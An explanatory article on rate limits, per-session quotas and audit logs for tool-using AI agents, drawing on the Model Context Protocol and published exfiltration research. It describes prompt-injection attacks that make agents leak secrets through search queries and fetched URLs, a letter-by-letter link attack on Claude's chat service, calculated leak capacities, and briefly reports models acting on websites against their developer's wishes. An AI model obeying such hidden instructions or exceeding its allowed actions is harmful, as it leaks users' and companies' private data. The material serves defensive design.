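# Rate limits, per-session quotas and audit logs for AI agents that use tools

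## What does it mean to limit an agent's tool calls?

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the program carries it out, and the model reads the result and chooses again. These actions are called tool calls, and they are requests to outside functions such as a web search or a database lookup. Companies limit them for much the same reasons that websites have long limited their visitors. Every call costs money and uses computing time, and software can make far more calls than a person would. Agents add a complication because the model picks its next call partly based on text it has just read, which a stranger may have written.

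A rate limit caps the number of calls an agent can make per unit of time, and the allowance refills as time passes. A quota caps the total for a session or period and does not refill until the next one. Many companies also keep an audit log, a lasting record of each call and whether it was allowed or refused. The log doesn't block calls, but people can use it afterwards to check which ones went through.

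### The agent loop

Suppose a company gives its staff a research assistant with three tools. A web search tool accepts queries of up to 120 characters, a page-fetch tool takes a web address and returns the page's text, and another tool searches the company's private documents. The company allows 100 calls per tool per session. (The assistant is an invented example and all its numbers are illustrative.) An employee asks which makers of a certain battery part have had recalls, and whether the company buys from any of them. The work then goes like this:

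1. The program sends the model the employee's question and a list of the tools, with each tool's name, description and accepted arguments.
2. The model writes a tool call, say a web search for "battery connector recall 2026".
3. The program runs the search and adds the results to the model's context, the text from which the model works.
4. The model reads the longer context and writes its next call, perhaps a fetch of one of the results, and later a search of the private documents for a supplier's name.
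5. The program and the model go on taking turns until the model writes an answer instead of a call, or something stops it.

*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, lists three conditions that end the loop: the agent meets its goal, refuses to continue, or exhausts its budget. A quota is one such budget.

A session is one continuous run of the loop, from the first instruction to the end. The assistant's tool surface is everything the model can reach, which consists of the tools and the arguments they accept. The assistant is a read-only agent, meaning its tools are designed to retrieve information and change nothing. For bigger jobs, an agent often starts other agents, called subagents, to do parts of its task. If the assistant divides ten suppliers among ten subagents, someone has to decide whether the subagents share one allowance of 100 searches or get 100 each.

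The stranger's text is a risk because of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent will read, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. One of the pages about recalls might contain a line, invisible to human readers, telling AI assistants to look up unreleased prices in the private documents and include them in the next web search. Dehghantanha gives the example of a coding assistant that opens a project's README file and finds an instruction to download and run a program. The survey advises operators to assume that the model may obey any malicious instruction that reaches it.

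### Four kinds of limit

People use "rate limit" loosely for several different controls, and the differences matter because each one leaves something else open.

A true rate limit on the assistant might be ten web searches a minute. That would spread out a sudden burst but do little to limit the total, because the assistant could still run 4,800 searches in an eight-hour session.

The assistant's cap of 100 calls per tool is a quota. It limits a session to 300 calls across its three tools, whether they take four minutes or all day. A thorough employee's 101st search therefore fails, however long the assistant waits. The main complaint against quotas is that they cause these false stops, in which a limit cuts off a legitimate session.

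A rate limit and a per-session quota can use the same number. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), a draft specification for a program that controls tool calls, sets a default limit of 100 calls per agent in any five minutes. This is far looser than the research assistant's cap, despite sounding similar, because it allows about 1,200 calls over an hour, the draft's default session lifetime.

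A cap on simultaneous calls doesn't fix an agent's rate of calls or their total. If the agent may have four page fetches open at once and each takes two seconds, it can fetch two pages a second. If each takes a fifth of a second, it can fetch twenty. The cap protects a server from pile-ups, and it slows the agent most when the server is already slow. Microsoft's draft caps sessions instead of calls. An agent may hold ten sessions by default, and when it opens an eleventh, the system closes the oldest, which could well be a long job that somebody is waiting for.

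Limits can also apply to the size of a single call, as the 120-character cap on search queries does. Microsoft's draft allows a call's arguments to run to 1,048,576 bytes, so one call in plain English could carry as much text as about 8,700 of the assistant's longest searches. A limiter that only counts calls would treat that call and a single search as equal. A size cap covers only the argument it applies to, so the web address sent to the page-fetch tool, which the model also chooses, needs its own cap. Operators can cap results too, for instance by cutting off fetched pages at a fixed length.

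### Who sets the limits

The agent's operator, here the company, wants to limit its spending and protect its private documents. It knows which employee started each session and can set a different limit for each tool, so setting per-session quotas is naturally its job.

The provider of a tool limits calls to protect its servers and its other customers, and often to support its pricing. The search company in the example sees one paying account with a lot of traffic, and may not know that the traffic comes from forty employees' sessions. The websites that the page-fetch tool visits have their own limits, and their operators may know even less about where the requests come from.

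The model's provider, the company that runs it, typically caps requests and tokens (the small chunks of text that models process) per minute to protect its computing capacity. These caps slow the agent's loop, since every turn needs a request to the model, but they don't set an exact limit on tool calls, because many models can make several calls in one turn.

An agent's operator and the companies that provide its tools rarely coordinate. An agent can therefore reach a search company's limit while it is still well within its operator's quota. It can also do something its operator would not have allowed without exceeding any provider's limit.

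### One call, from request to result or refusal

Suppose the assistant reaches its tools through the Model Context Protocol (2026), the common standard for connecting agents to tools. The protocol's maintainers reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of their main developer kits in July. A client is the part of the agent's program that sends calls to tools, and a server is a program that provides the tools. The company has put a gateway between the client and the server, which counts calls, allows or refuses them, and records them. The assistant has made 37 web searches, and the model now writes the call for a 38th.

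The model writes out a tool call, which the client then sends as a request in HTTP, the web's ordinary message format. The Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires the client to copy the tool's name into a header, a labelled line at the top of the request, so the gateway can count a web search without opening the body. A server that processes the body must reject any request whose header and body disagree. Otherwise, a faulty or hostile client could label a document search as a web search, and the gateway would add it to the wrong count.

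Next the gateway decides whether to allow the call. Microsoft's draft requires it to check a list of forbidden tools, then a list of permitted ones, then ask for approval if the tool is sensitive, and finally check the agent's remaining budget. A person can therefore approve a sensitive call that the gateway then refuses because the agent has reached its limit. The draft is also unclear about whether refused calls count against the budget. Under one clause, every call the gateway intercepts uses a unit of budget, but the budget check comes last, so a forbidden call would fail before reaching it. If the gateway itself breaks down, it must deny the call. It must also record every decision.

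The 38th search is within the quota, so the gateway raises the count and forwards the request. The server runs the search and returns the result through the gateway, and the client adds it to the model's context.

When an agent sends more requests than a web server allows, the standard reply is a 429 response. *Additional HTTP Status Codes* (Nottingham and Fielding, 2012) defines this response for a user who has sent too many requests in a given amount of time. The reply may include a Retry-After header that gives the waiting time. In the paper's example, the wait is 3,600 seconds on a site that allows each logged-in user 50 requests an hour. The paper doesn't specify how a server should identify users or count requests. Servers also don't have to send the reply, because answering a flood of requests uses resources and dropping the connection may be better.

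Retry-After suits a rate limit, where waiting helps, but not the assistant's quota, since no wait within the session will restore the searches. A gateway that enforces a quota does better to state that the allowance is used up. To warn clients before they reach a limit, *RateLimit header fields for HTTP* (Polli, Martinez and Miller, 2026) proposes headers in which a server advertises its quota policy and current limits. The proposal was still a draft in May 2026.

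When a client receives a 429 response, the model may never see it. The client might wait and resend the request, or it might report the error to the model. The Model Context Protocol has a format for such reports, the tool execution error, which is an ordinary tool result with an error flag. A sample in the protocol's March 2025 version returns the text "Failed to fetch weather data: API rate limit exceeded". In that sample, a service behind the tool refused the request, so a call that the company's gateway has approved can still fail later. The current transport rules give the 429 code no special role, so each developer chooses how to pass on a refusal.

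### Why the count sits outside the model

Writing "make no more than 100 searches" in the model's instructions would be simpler, and knowing its allowance can help the model plan. But the instruction fails as a limit, for reasons that have little to do with how capable the model is.

Prompt injection is the plainest reason to enforce the limit outside the model. Hidden text that can persuade the model to search for unreleased prices can also persuade it that the limit no longer applies. Dehghantanha treats the language model as an untrusted generator of code, whose output other software must check before anything runs, and places resource limits in the layer that executes the tools. A counter in that layer is a number in a program's memory, so text on a web page that persuades the model does not lift the limit.

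The model also can't reliably count its own calls, because it has access only to its context. In a long session, many agent programs replace early steps in the context with a summary. A subagent's calls usually appear in its own context and not in its parent's. When a client automatically resends a failed request, the second request doesn't appear in the model's context, though the search company may bill for both.

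Moving the count to a gateway solves this only for calls that pass through the gateway. The research assistant has no other way to reach the internet. An agent that can also run code on a machine with an open internet connection could fetch pages directly, and the gateway wouldn't count those fetches. The operator has to block such routes before relying on the gateway's count.

### What the Model Context Protocol requires

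The Model Context Protocol (2026) has one line on limits and one on logs. Servers *must* "rate limit tool invocations", and clients *should* "log tool usage for audit purposes". In internet standards, "must" marks an absolute requirement and "should" a recommendation that a developer may set aside for a good reason. Both lines were already in the November version of the Model Context Protocol (2024). The current version dates from 28 July 2026, and the maintainers plan to release the next on 30 March 2027, according to the Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026).

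The rule on rate limits doesn't specify a number of calls, a period, or whose calls to add together, so the operator of a server that allowed a million calls a second could claim to comply. The rule also applies only to servers, so it doesn't require the company in the example to put a quota on its own assistant. Logging is a "should", so it isn't strictly required of anyone.

The July version also made per-session quotas harder to build on the protocol alone. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records that the maintainers removed sessions from the protocol, along with the header that identified them. Each request is now independent, and any copy of a server can answer it. A server that needs to connect one call to the next can issue an identifier, which the model then passes back as an argument. This works for a shopping basket but is a poor basis for a quota, because a model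 that drops the identifier and requests a new one may get a fresh allowance. It is safer for the operator's own software, which starts the session and can detect when it ends, to label each call with its session before the gateway counts it.

The same version did make it easier to count calls per tool, through the headers that carry tool names. The maintainers warn that a gateway that limits calls by header should reject requests under older protocol versions, because those versions don't require servers to check the header against the body.

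The Model Context Protocol still advises clients to log tool usage, although its maintainers have deprecated a feature called Logging, which means they have marked it for removal and advise new projects not to use it. That feature, described in the Model Context Protocol's *Logging* (2026), was never an audit log. It covers messages that a server sends to a client about the server's own workings, such as a failed database connection. For these messages, the maintainers now point developers to a program's ordinary error output or to OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting records from running software. The Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026) makes the feature eligible for removal in the first version released on or after 28 July 2027, which on the new schedule means September of that year.

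## What harm can an agent do if it can only read?

A read-only agent can disclose sensitive data, even though it can't send an email, delete a file or pay an invoice. The research assistant seems to be read-only, but to look something up on the web, it has to send a request to a computer that somebody else runs. The model writes part of that request, so its mistakes may not stay in its answer, where someone can check them. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, points out that reading sensitive data may change nothing in a system, yet a disclosure can't always be undone.

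An agent that can only read can still do harm in three ways. Its requests can carry private data out of the company, a request can trigger an action on the website that receives it, and the agent can collect records that are harmless individually but harmful together.

### Private data in a query or a web address

A web address can hold extra text after the site's name, and the site receives all of it. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that websites commonly log the addresses visitors request. Whoever runs the site can therefore read anything an agent has put in the address. An outbound channel is any part of a request that can carry information out. The research assistant's two obvious outbound channels are the words of its searches and the addresses of the pages it fetches.

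Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, tested whether a stranger could make an agent use such a channel. Their agent could search a fictional company's knowledge base, which contained a secret about an internal project, and could retrieve web pages. They asked it to summarise a blog post in which they had hidden instructions in white text on a white background. The instructions told the agent to look up the secret and then request a page from the researchers' server with the secret in the address, and the attack counted as successful if the secret reached the server.

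The researchers used 89 templates for the hidden instructions and 12 variations of each, including the original wording, a Hindi translation and several encodings. That made 1,068 attempts on each of 28 models. Grok 4 complied in 72.4% of them, far more than the next two models, Mercury (29.1%) and the larger of two Qwen3 models (28.3%). Fifteen of the 28 complied less than 2% of the time. Six of those never complied: two models each from OpenAI and Amazon, and one each from Google and Anthropic. Model size didn't predict compliance. The larger Qwen3 model was much easier to trick than the smaller one, but of two Hermes 4 models, the smaller was much easier to trick.

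The real risk could be higher or lower than these percentages suggest. The researchers sent the agent straight to the malicious page, whereas a real attacker would first have to get the agent to find it, and they added no safeguards beyond the model's own training. But they tried each version only once, and an attacker can keep trying. If, for illustration, one hostile page in a hundred worked and each attempt was independent, an agent that read fifty such pages would have about a 40% chance of complying at least once. The models are all at least a year old, so the ranking is of little use for choosing one today.

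Rall and colleagues propose training models on known attacks as a defence, and they credit the low rates of OpenAI's models to training on cases where text from a tool conflicts with higher-ranked instructions. They also propose a public catalogue of attacks, monitoring for unusual behaviour while the agent runs, a software layer that checks each action against fixed rules, and security policies written into the agent's code. They do not propose a limit on the number of calls, and it would not have helped, because the attack needs only one fetch to read the instructions, one search to find the secret and one more fetch to send it. The research assistant would still have 98 of its 100 page fetches left.

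The user would probably not notice. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) ran a similar attack 480 times on one small open model, and data leaked in 423 runs (88%). The agent's final answer looked normal in 95% of the successful attacks. The setup favoured the attacker, because the researchers put the sensitive data directly in the model's context and gave the model very few instructions of its own. Still, the agent never contacted the attacker's server in 120 runs with harmless pages, so the hidden text was the cause.

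An operator could have the agent ask its user before every fetch. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined eight widely used coding agents in *Takedown*, leaving them unnamed while reporting flaws to the makers. Four had a built-in tool for fetching web pages, and one of the four used it without asking the user. Another always asked before using its own fetch tool, but a Microsoft web search extension for that agent didn't ask. A user who had seen the agent request permission could easily have assumed that it always would. The agent let extension makers decide whether their tools needed approval, and seven of the ten most-installed extensions that supplied tools didn't ask for it.

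Asking the user for approval can fail. Lan and colleagues argue that users usually can't tell whether a request described as a connectivity check is genuine. A user who has to approve 100 fetches in a session is also unlikely to read the last address very carefully.

An agent that can write the address itself needs only one call to leak a short secret. A budget figure or a password fits easily into an address or a 120-character search query.

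### When a website acts on a read

By convention, reading a web page is supposed to be harmless. Browsers normally use a type of request called GET to retrieve a page, and other types, such as POST, to submit information. Web standards class GET as "safe". The definition, quoted in thoughtbot's *HTTP Safety Doesn't Happen by Accident*, is that a safe request is "essentially read-only", so the program that sends it neither asks for nor expects a change on the server. Browsers rely on this when they load pages in advance, according to MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)*.

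Nothing forces a website to follow the convention. According to an O'Reilly guide to HTTP, a safe request may still cause an action, because that is up to the site's developers. If a developer puts "unsubscribe", "confirm" or "approve" behind an ordinary link, any program that follows the link triggers the action.

The research assistant could do this without any attacker. Suppose the company's private documents include an email asking a manager to approve a supplier's quote. The email contains a link with a one-time code in the address that lets the manager approve the quote without logging in. The assistant finds the email while checking suppliers and fetches the link to see what the quote covers. If the supplier's site treats a plain page request as approval, the company has now accepted the quote, and the gateway has recorded one ordinary page fetch.

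An agent that is logged in as its user can do much more harm by reading. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes browser agents by how much they share with the user. Some run as extensions in the user's browser and inherit every logged-in account. Others open a clean browser on the user's machine or an isolated one on a remote machine. A website generally can't tell whether the agent or the user sent a request from the user's logged-in browser. The assistant's page-fetch tool has no logins, so it can only trigger links that work without a login, and most dangerous links need one.

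If the fetch tool runs inside the company's network, it may also reach internal pages that an outsider can't. Some of those pages may have no login because their developers expected only staff to visit. Lan and colleagues compare such attacks to server-side request forgery, an older attack in which an outsider gets a company's server to send requests for them.

An agent's access can also stop being read-only. The company might approve a connector (a ready-made link to another service) because it can only search, and an update might then add a tool that changes records. OpenAI recommends keeping such additions switched off until the person responsible has reviewed them. In October 2026, Anthropic reported cases in which its own models had acted on websites against its wishes.

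Here too, one call is enough to do harm, and a quota of a hundred calls would not stop the assistant from following the first approval link. A quota could limit the damage if an agent were working through a long list of links, but the operator does better to keep logins away from the fetch tool and block addresses that contain one-time codes.

### Records that are harmless one by one

Counting calls helps most directly against bulk collection. An employee can look up one colleague's travel booking without doing anything wrong, but somebody with every booking, meeting and visitor record for the past six months may be able to work out that the company is about to buy a competitor. The assistant's document search could supply those records one at a time, each to a person allowed to see it.

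If each search returns ten records (again an illustrative figure), the quota of 100 searches limits a session to 1,000 records. Without a quota, the agent could copy everything it can reach. The quota only works if the company also caps the size of results, because a search that returned 500 records would reach the same total in two calls. An employee can also get another 1,000 records by starting a second session. Bulk reading also costs money and loads servers, but it would harm privacy even if it did neither.

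Security specialists call this the mosaic effect, since small pieces reveal more together than they do apart. An outsider who collects the agent's queries can also combine them in this way. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 1,001 research tasks, most of which required an agent to alternate between a company's private documents and the web. A second language model saw only the web queries, in order, and tried to work out private facts from them. Nobody had planted instructions for the agent to follow.

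In one example, the agent searches twice for how much a retailer's online traffic grew in 2020. It finds the figure, 15%, in a private document and includes it in a third search because the next question depends on it. An observer who has all three queries can guess that the retailer's traffic grew by 15%, although no single query reveals this.

The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, in two ways, and the results show how far the number of queries matters:

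| Version of the model | Tasks solved | Tasks that leaked | Web queries per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.7% | 34.0% | 3.8 |
| Trained only to solve tasks | 59.3% | 51.8% | 7.4 |
| Trained to solve tasks and protect privacy | 58.1% | 6.5% | 5.1 |

Training for success alone made the model search more, which gave the observer more to work with. A quota would limit the number of searches, but the wording of queries also affects how much they leak. The model with privacy training searched more than the original too, yet it leaked about a fifth as often. The main difference was that only 16.8% of its queries named the company, compared with 42.9% before training. Warning the untrained model about leaks brought the leak rate down to 25.5%, mostly because it searched less.

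A quota of 100 searches would have made no difference to any of these models, which leaked using fewer than eight searches on average. The tasks averaged 3.4 steps, so a quota low enough to prevent the leaks would probably have prevented much of the work too.

The test deliberately favored the observer, which saw every query from a single task with no others mixed in. The research assistant's search company sees many employees' queries mixed together, which should make the observer's task harder, though Gurung and colleagues did not test that. A better observer could also uncover more. When the researchers replaced both the observer and the judge with a stronger model, Opus 4.7, on a sample of 100 tasks, the privacy-trained model's measured leak rate rose from 7.3% to 14.3%.

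### The conditions for a leak

To steal data through an agent, an attacker needs the agent to have three things at once: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside (Willison, 2025, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*). The research assistant has all three. Its document search reaches private data, the pages it fetches are untrusted content, and its searches and fetches can send data out. According to lecture slides from UT Austin, removing any one of the three stops the theft.

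Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a rule for designers. An agent may have at most two of these properties in a session unless a person supervises it or there is another reliable check. Meta's version of the last property covers changing things as well as communicating, so it also includes the approval link.

Theft through hidden instructions requires all three conditions, but an accidental leak requires only private data and an outbound channel. The agents that Gurung and colleagues tested had both, and they leaked secrets without any input from an attacker. Removing every hidden instruction from the web would not prevent such leaks.

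If the company took away the assistant's web search and page-fetch tools, leaving only the document search, the assistant would be close to a truly closed agent. It would still have private data. It might also have untrusted content, because company documents include invoices and emails that outsiders wrote, and Rall and colleagues warn that attackers could hide instructions in those. The missing condition would be an outbound channel. Hidden text in an invoice could make the assistant's answer wrong, but it couldn't make the assistant send the company's prices to anyone.

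An agent that can't fetch web pages can still leak data through the program that displays its answers. Chat apps often request a linked page to show a preview of it. PromptArmor, which tests combinations of agents and chat apps, warns that data can leave this way as soon as an agent posts a link, even if nobody clicks on it. Lee and colleagues found a similar gap in a coding agent that had no fetch tool. Its diagram viewer loaded images from outside addresses, and those addresses could carry data until the maker patched the flaw. A closed agent therefore has to display its answers in a program that loads nothing from outside addresses.

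Even after the web tools are removed, an employee can use the agent to collect records in bulk, so a quota on document searches is still worth having.

### Removing a tool or counting its calls

For many agents, removing a tool or restricting where it can connect prevents more harm than any quota. An assistant that answers questions about the staff handbook doesn't need to fetch web pages. A fetch tool capped at 100 calls would still give an attacker 100 chances to get data out, and removing the tool would eliminate them.

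Lan and colleagues tested several defences, with 30 runs for each. With no defence, data leaked in every run. Telling the model never to obey web content reduced this to two-thirds of runs. An allowlist, which lets the agent contact only approved sites, stopped every leak, although the model tried to send the data in every run. This result was close to guaranteed, because the researchers had picked an attacker's site that was plainly not on the list. They acknowledge that real attackers can use a hacked site that is on the list, or an approved site that forwards visitors elsewhere. But the comparison still strongly favours the allowlist, because a quota of 100 would have stopped none of the 30 attacks.

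Doing the work in a particular order can also remove a condition. Meta suggests that an agent could begin with internet access and no private data, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. This would work well for the earlier battery question, because the assistant could find the recalls on the web, give up its web tools, and only then check the company's suppliers. The approach would not work for research where a fact from a private document determines the next web search, as in the tasks that Gurung and colleagues designed.

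A fixed list of sites is a poor fit for an assistant meant to search the open web, so OpenAI checks the exact address instead. Its agents may automatically fetch an address that an independent crawler has already found in public, because such an address is unlikely to contain a user's secrets. For any other address, the agent must look elsewhere or get the user's agreement first. According to *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on the security research blog Embrace The Red, this makes attacks more complex but doesn't solve the problem.

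Controls on page addresses don't cover the search tool. The search company receives every query, so any allowlist would include it, and the accidental leaks in *MosaicLeaks* would still get through. To reduce these leaks, the operator has to change what the queries contain. Gurung and colleagues found that removing all names from queries before sending them, in addition to privacy training, cut the leak rate to 1.1%, while the share of tasks solved fell to 52.6%.

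Restricting which addresses an agent can fetch can also force a thief to use many calls instead of one, which makes a quota useful. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, in a version from early 2026, states that Claude can fetch only addresses that came from the user or from earlier results. In July, Willison (2026) described how Ayush Paul got around a similar rule in Claude's chat service. Paul's site offered the agent a series of links, one for each letter, and got it to spell out private details by choosing which links to follow. This gave the site the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since closed the gap by no longer letting the tool follow links in fetched pages.

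That attack needed roughly one fetch per letter, so a cap of ten fetches would have stopped it after about ten letters, while a cap of 100 would have left room for all three details. How much data a quota lets through depends on how much each call can carry. *Web fetch tool* listed a cap on fetches among its remedies for data theft, along with restricting domains and disabling the tool, but the tool had no cap by default. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), which covers models that someone has tampered with to make them leak, calls for combining approved destinations with per-tool quotas that also limit the volume of data. It leaves testing that combination to future work.

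## How much can a quota keep from leaking?

The most an agent can leak in a session is the number of calls it can make multiplied by the information each call can carry. For the research assistant's web searches, that is 9,000 bytes. This is too little to hold the company's entire document store, but a single password would fit in a small part of one search.

### The most that a search can carry

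A choice among M possibilities carries at most log2(M) bits of information, so a choice among four carries at most two bits. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) uses this rule to prove a limit on how fast a thief could smuggle a language model's weights out of a server without getting caught.

An attacker who controls the wording of a search can choose any text that fits. If the tool accepts L characters from an alphabet of A symbols, there are A^L different searches of full length. One search therefore carries at most log2(A^L) bits, which equals L × log2(A). Each further search can carry the same amount again, so the limit for N calls is:

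N × L × log2(A) bits

Suppose the search tool accepts 64 symbols: capital and small letters, digits, a space and a hyphen. Each character then carries log2(64) = 6 bits. A 120-character search carries 720 bits, or 90 bytes, and 100 searches carry 72,000 bits, or 9,000 bytes. (A search can also be shorter than 120 characters, but that adds only about 0.02 bits per search.)

A 256-bit key, a common length in encryption, takes up 43 of those characters, so one search could carry two keys. To keep one key from fitting, the company would have to limit the assistant's searches to a total of 42 characters per session.

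The quota is more effective against bulk theft. If the company has 10,000 customers whose email addresses average 25 characters, a plain list of the addresses takes 250,000 bytes and would take 28 sessions to leak. But some valuable records are compact. A 16-digit card number holds about 53 bits, so 100 searches could carry more than 1,300 card numbers.

The amount that can leak also depends on how many different characters the tool accepts. If it accepts any of the about 150,000 characters in Unicode, the standard that covers the world's writing systems, each character can carry about 17 bits instead of 6, and the session's total nearly triples. An operator can avoid this by capping bytes instead of characters.

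Published defaults can be much looser than the assistant's limits. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes a program that checks an agent's tool calls before they run. It refuses any text argument over 10,000 characters and stops each tool after 100 calls per session. At 6 bits per character, one argument can carry 7,500 bytes, and 100 calls can carry 750,000 bytes, about 83 times the assistant's limit. Chinaei meant the length limit to stop bulk theft, but 750 kB could hold the list of 10,000 email addresses three times. A tool with two such arguments could carry twice as much.

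The program is stricter where Chinaei expects attackers to hide data. It allows 100 characters in free-text fields with names such as "note" or "comment", and 50 in optional text fields, which is still enough for a 256-bit key.

The formula covers one argument of one tool, so the operator has to add up the capacity of all the outbound channels. Anthropic's fetch tool rejects web addresses longer than 250 characters. If the research assistant's fetch tool had the same cap and the model could write all 250 characters freely, 100 fetches would carry 18,750 bytes, about twice as much as the assistant's searches. Anthropic doesn't let the model write addresses freely, and that restriction shrinks the channel far more than the length cap does.

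### Choosing from a list of links

If the assistant could fetch only addresses that a search had returned, hidden instructions could no longer make it put a key in an address, but its choice of address would still carry information. In *Towards Quantification of Network-Based Information Leaks via HTTP*, Borders and Prakash count up to log2(n) bits each time someone follows one of n links. With ten search results, the limit is about 3.3 bits per fetch, or 332 bits over 100 fetches.

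A hundred of these choices carry less than half as much information as one free-text search. They could still leak a 256-bit key, but that would take 78 fetches, so the exact size of the quota starts to matter. With a quota of 50 fetches, the thief would get about 166 bits of the key, and the remaining 90 would take far too long to guess.

The leak works only if a single outsider can see all the choices. The owner of an ordinary website can see visits to its own pages but not to the other nine results, so the attacker needs to own all the result pages or have access to their visitor records. In the attack on Claude's chat service, Paul's site avoided this problem by supplying all the links, one for each letter. A choice among 26 letters carries 4.7 bits, which would cut the number of fetches needed to leak a 256-bit key to 55.

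OpenAI checks addresses against a crawler's list of public ones, which leaves a similar gap. Embrace The Red points out that a large blog probably has 36 indexed pages, enough to stand for every letter and digit, and that an attacker could give the model a code that uses thousands of pages. Extra pages help the attacker only modestly, though, because doubling their number adds one bit per fetch. With 4,096 pages, each fetch carries 12 bits, and leaking the key takes 22 fetches.

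The same post suggests that the agent shouldn't visit an address twice in one session, or that it should reuse a stored copy so the site never receives the second request. An attacker with 36 pages could then use each page only once, so the visits would carry at most about 140 bits, compared with 517 bits for 100 unrestricted choices. The rule would make little difference if the attacker had thousands of pages.

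### Why real leaks are usually smaller

To reach these limits, an agent would have to use every call to leak data, fill every search query to its maximum length and encode the data without a mistake. It would then have no searches left to answer the user's original question.

Ordinary searches also carry much less than 6 bits per character, because English is predictable. Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that it carries roughly one bit per letter, so a 120-character search in plain English would carry about 120 bits instead of 720. Most of those bits concern the topic of the search and reveal nothing private.

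Borders and Prakash measured how much of real web traffic is predictable in this way. They recorded six half-hour browsing sessions and discounted whatever was predictable, such as repeated headers and addresses that had appeared as links. This left 0.3% to 6% of the original size. A session on Facebook sent 1.4 million bytes of requests, of which about 15,000 could have carried new information. A session on a blog could have carried 351 bytes of new information, or 1.8 bytes per request.

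The study's method can be applied to agents, but its percentages don't transfer directly, because web pages have changed a great deal since then and its subjects were people with browsers. A gateway could use the method to count the information a session might have sent, instead of counting calls. Fetching one of ten listed results would use 3.3 bits of the quota, and a search would use up to 720. The same 9,000-byte quota would then last far longer for a session that mostly followed links than for one that mostly wrote searches.

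Neither the study nor the formula above accounts for timing. If an agent could wait a whole number of seconds from one to eight before each request, an outsider who received the requests could read up to three more bits from each pause. Limits on the text of a call don't reduce this leak.

Even a tiny leak can do serious damage. An attacker who already has a list of the company's 1,000 customers, and wants to know which one is about to leave, needs only about 10 bits. Choosing one of ten links three times would be enough to send them. One bit is enough to reveal whether the company plans to buy a particular competitor. The number of bits needed depends on how many possibilities the attacker still has to rule out, which can be far fewer than the length of the secret suggests.

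### Counting records instead of calls

The calculation so far covers data going out. A quota on calls limits data coming in only if the size of results is also capped, and that cap can be very loose.

*memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) proposes a common format for the memory systems in which agents store facts between sessions. A request to read from memory returns five records by default, but the agent can ask for up to 1,000. Under a quota of 100 calls, an agent can therefore read 500 records at the default setting or 100,000 at the maximum. The agent doesn't need good search terms, because the first version has no cutoff for relevance and fills its answer with the nearest records it has. In a test with eight questions that had no matching record, it returned records every time.

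Munirathinam presents the maximum of 1,000 as a safeguard against extracting a whole store in one call, but acknowledges that a caller who has an agent's identifier can still extract everything that agent has stored, because the format has no rate limit on reads. Munirathinam plans to add a read budget for each agent in the next version. Until then, a log of every read would let someone notice the theft afterwards.

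A quota on reading should count records. For example, the research assistant's gateway could allow 1,000 records from the private documents per session. Before forwarding a search, it would cap the requested number of results at what remained of the quota. If the search tool had no setting for the number of results, the gateway would have to count the returned results and remove any excess before the model received them.

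Counting distinct records distinguishes a thorough employee from a thief better than counting calls does. The employee's session may return to the same contract five times, but rereading it exposes nothing new. A thief copying the document store has to keep requesting new records. To count this way, the gateway has to remember which records it has already delivered.

Records also vary in size. Anthropic estimates that an average web page takes about 2,500 tokens and a research paper about 125,000, so one fetch can bring in fifty times as much text as another. Its fetch tool has an optional setting that cuts off long pages at an approximate number of tokens. For private documents, an operator may want to limit both the number of records and the amount of text, since a cap on text alone would let an agent collect thousands of very short records, such as names with salaries.

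Neither limit covers a tool that returns totals. If the document search reports that 14 contracts mention a certain supplier, the agent learns something about all 14 without receiving any of them.

### What statisticians learned about query limits

Census offices and hospitals faced this problem decades before AI agents existed, when they wanted to let researchers ask for totals and averages without revealing anything about any one person. An obvious safeguard is to refuse questions about very small groups. In 1979, Dorothy Denning, Peter Denning and Mayer Schwartz showed that an attacker can easily get around this safeguard with what they called a tracker.

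Suppose a company has 200 employees, and its pay database answers only questions about groups of 10 to 190 people. (All the figures in this example are illustrative.) An attacker wants the salary of the only lawyer in the Dublin office. The database would refuse a question about that one person, so the attacker picks a large group as a tracker, say the 80 people in sales, and asks for four totals:

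| Group | Total pay |
|---|---|
| Everyone in sales | 4,000,000 |
| Everyone not in sales | 6,000,000 |
| Everyone in sales, plus the Dublin lawyer | 4,058,000 |
| Everyone not in sales, plus the Dublin lawyer | 6,000,000 |

The last two totals add up to 10,058,000. Their groups count the lawyer twice and every other employee once, so subtracting the first two totals leaves the lawyer's salary, 58,000. The method works even if the attacker doesn't know whether the lawyer belongs to the tracker group. All four groups are large enough for the database to answer.

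A quota of 100 questions does little to stop this attack. The attacker can reuse the first two totals, so each salary after the first takes only two more questions, and 100 questions reveal 49 salaries. The company would have to allow at most three questions for the quota to stop the attack, and even then an attacker who knew that the lawyer didn't work in sales would need only two.

The modern approach is for a database to add a little random noise to each answer. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith set out the theory, now called differential privacy, in 2006. A number called ε (epsilon) measures how much an answer can reveal about one person. Adding or removing any one person's record can change the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e^ε, where e is about 2.718. If ε is small, the answer is almost equally likely with or without that person's record.

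An operator can therefore add up the privacy loss from many questions. If the noise in each answer is independent, the factors for k answers multiply to at most e^(kε), so k answers with a loss of ε each have a total loss of at most kε. The operator can set a limit on the total, called a privacy budget, and stop answering when the questions have used it up. With a budget of 1 and a loss of 0.1 per question, the database answers ten questions.

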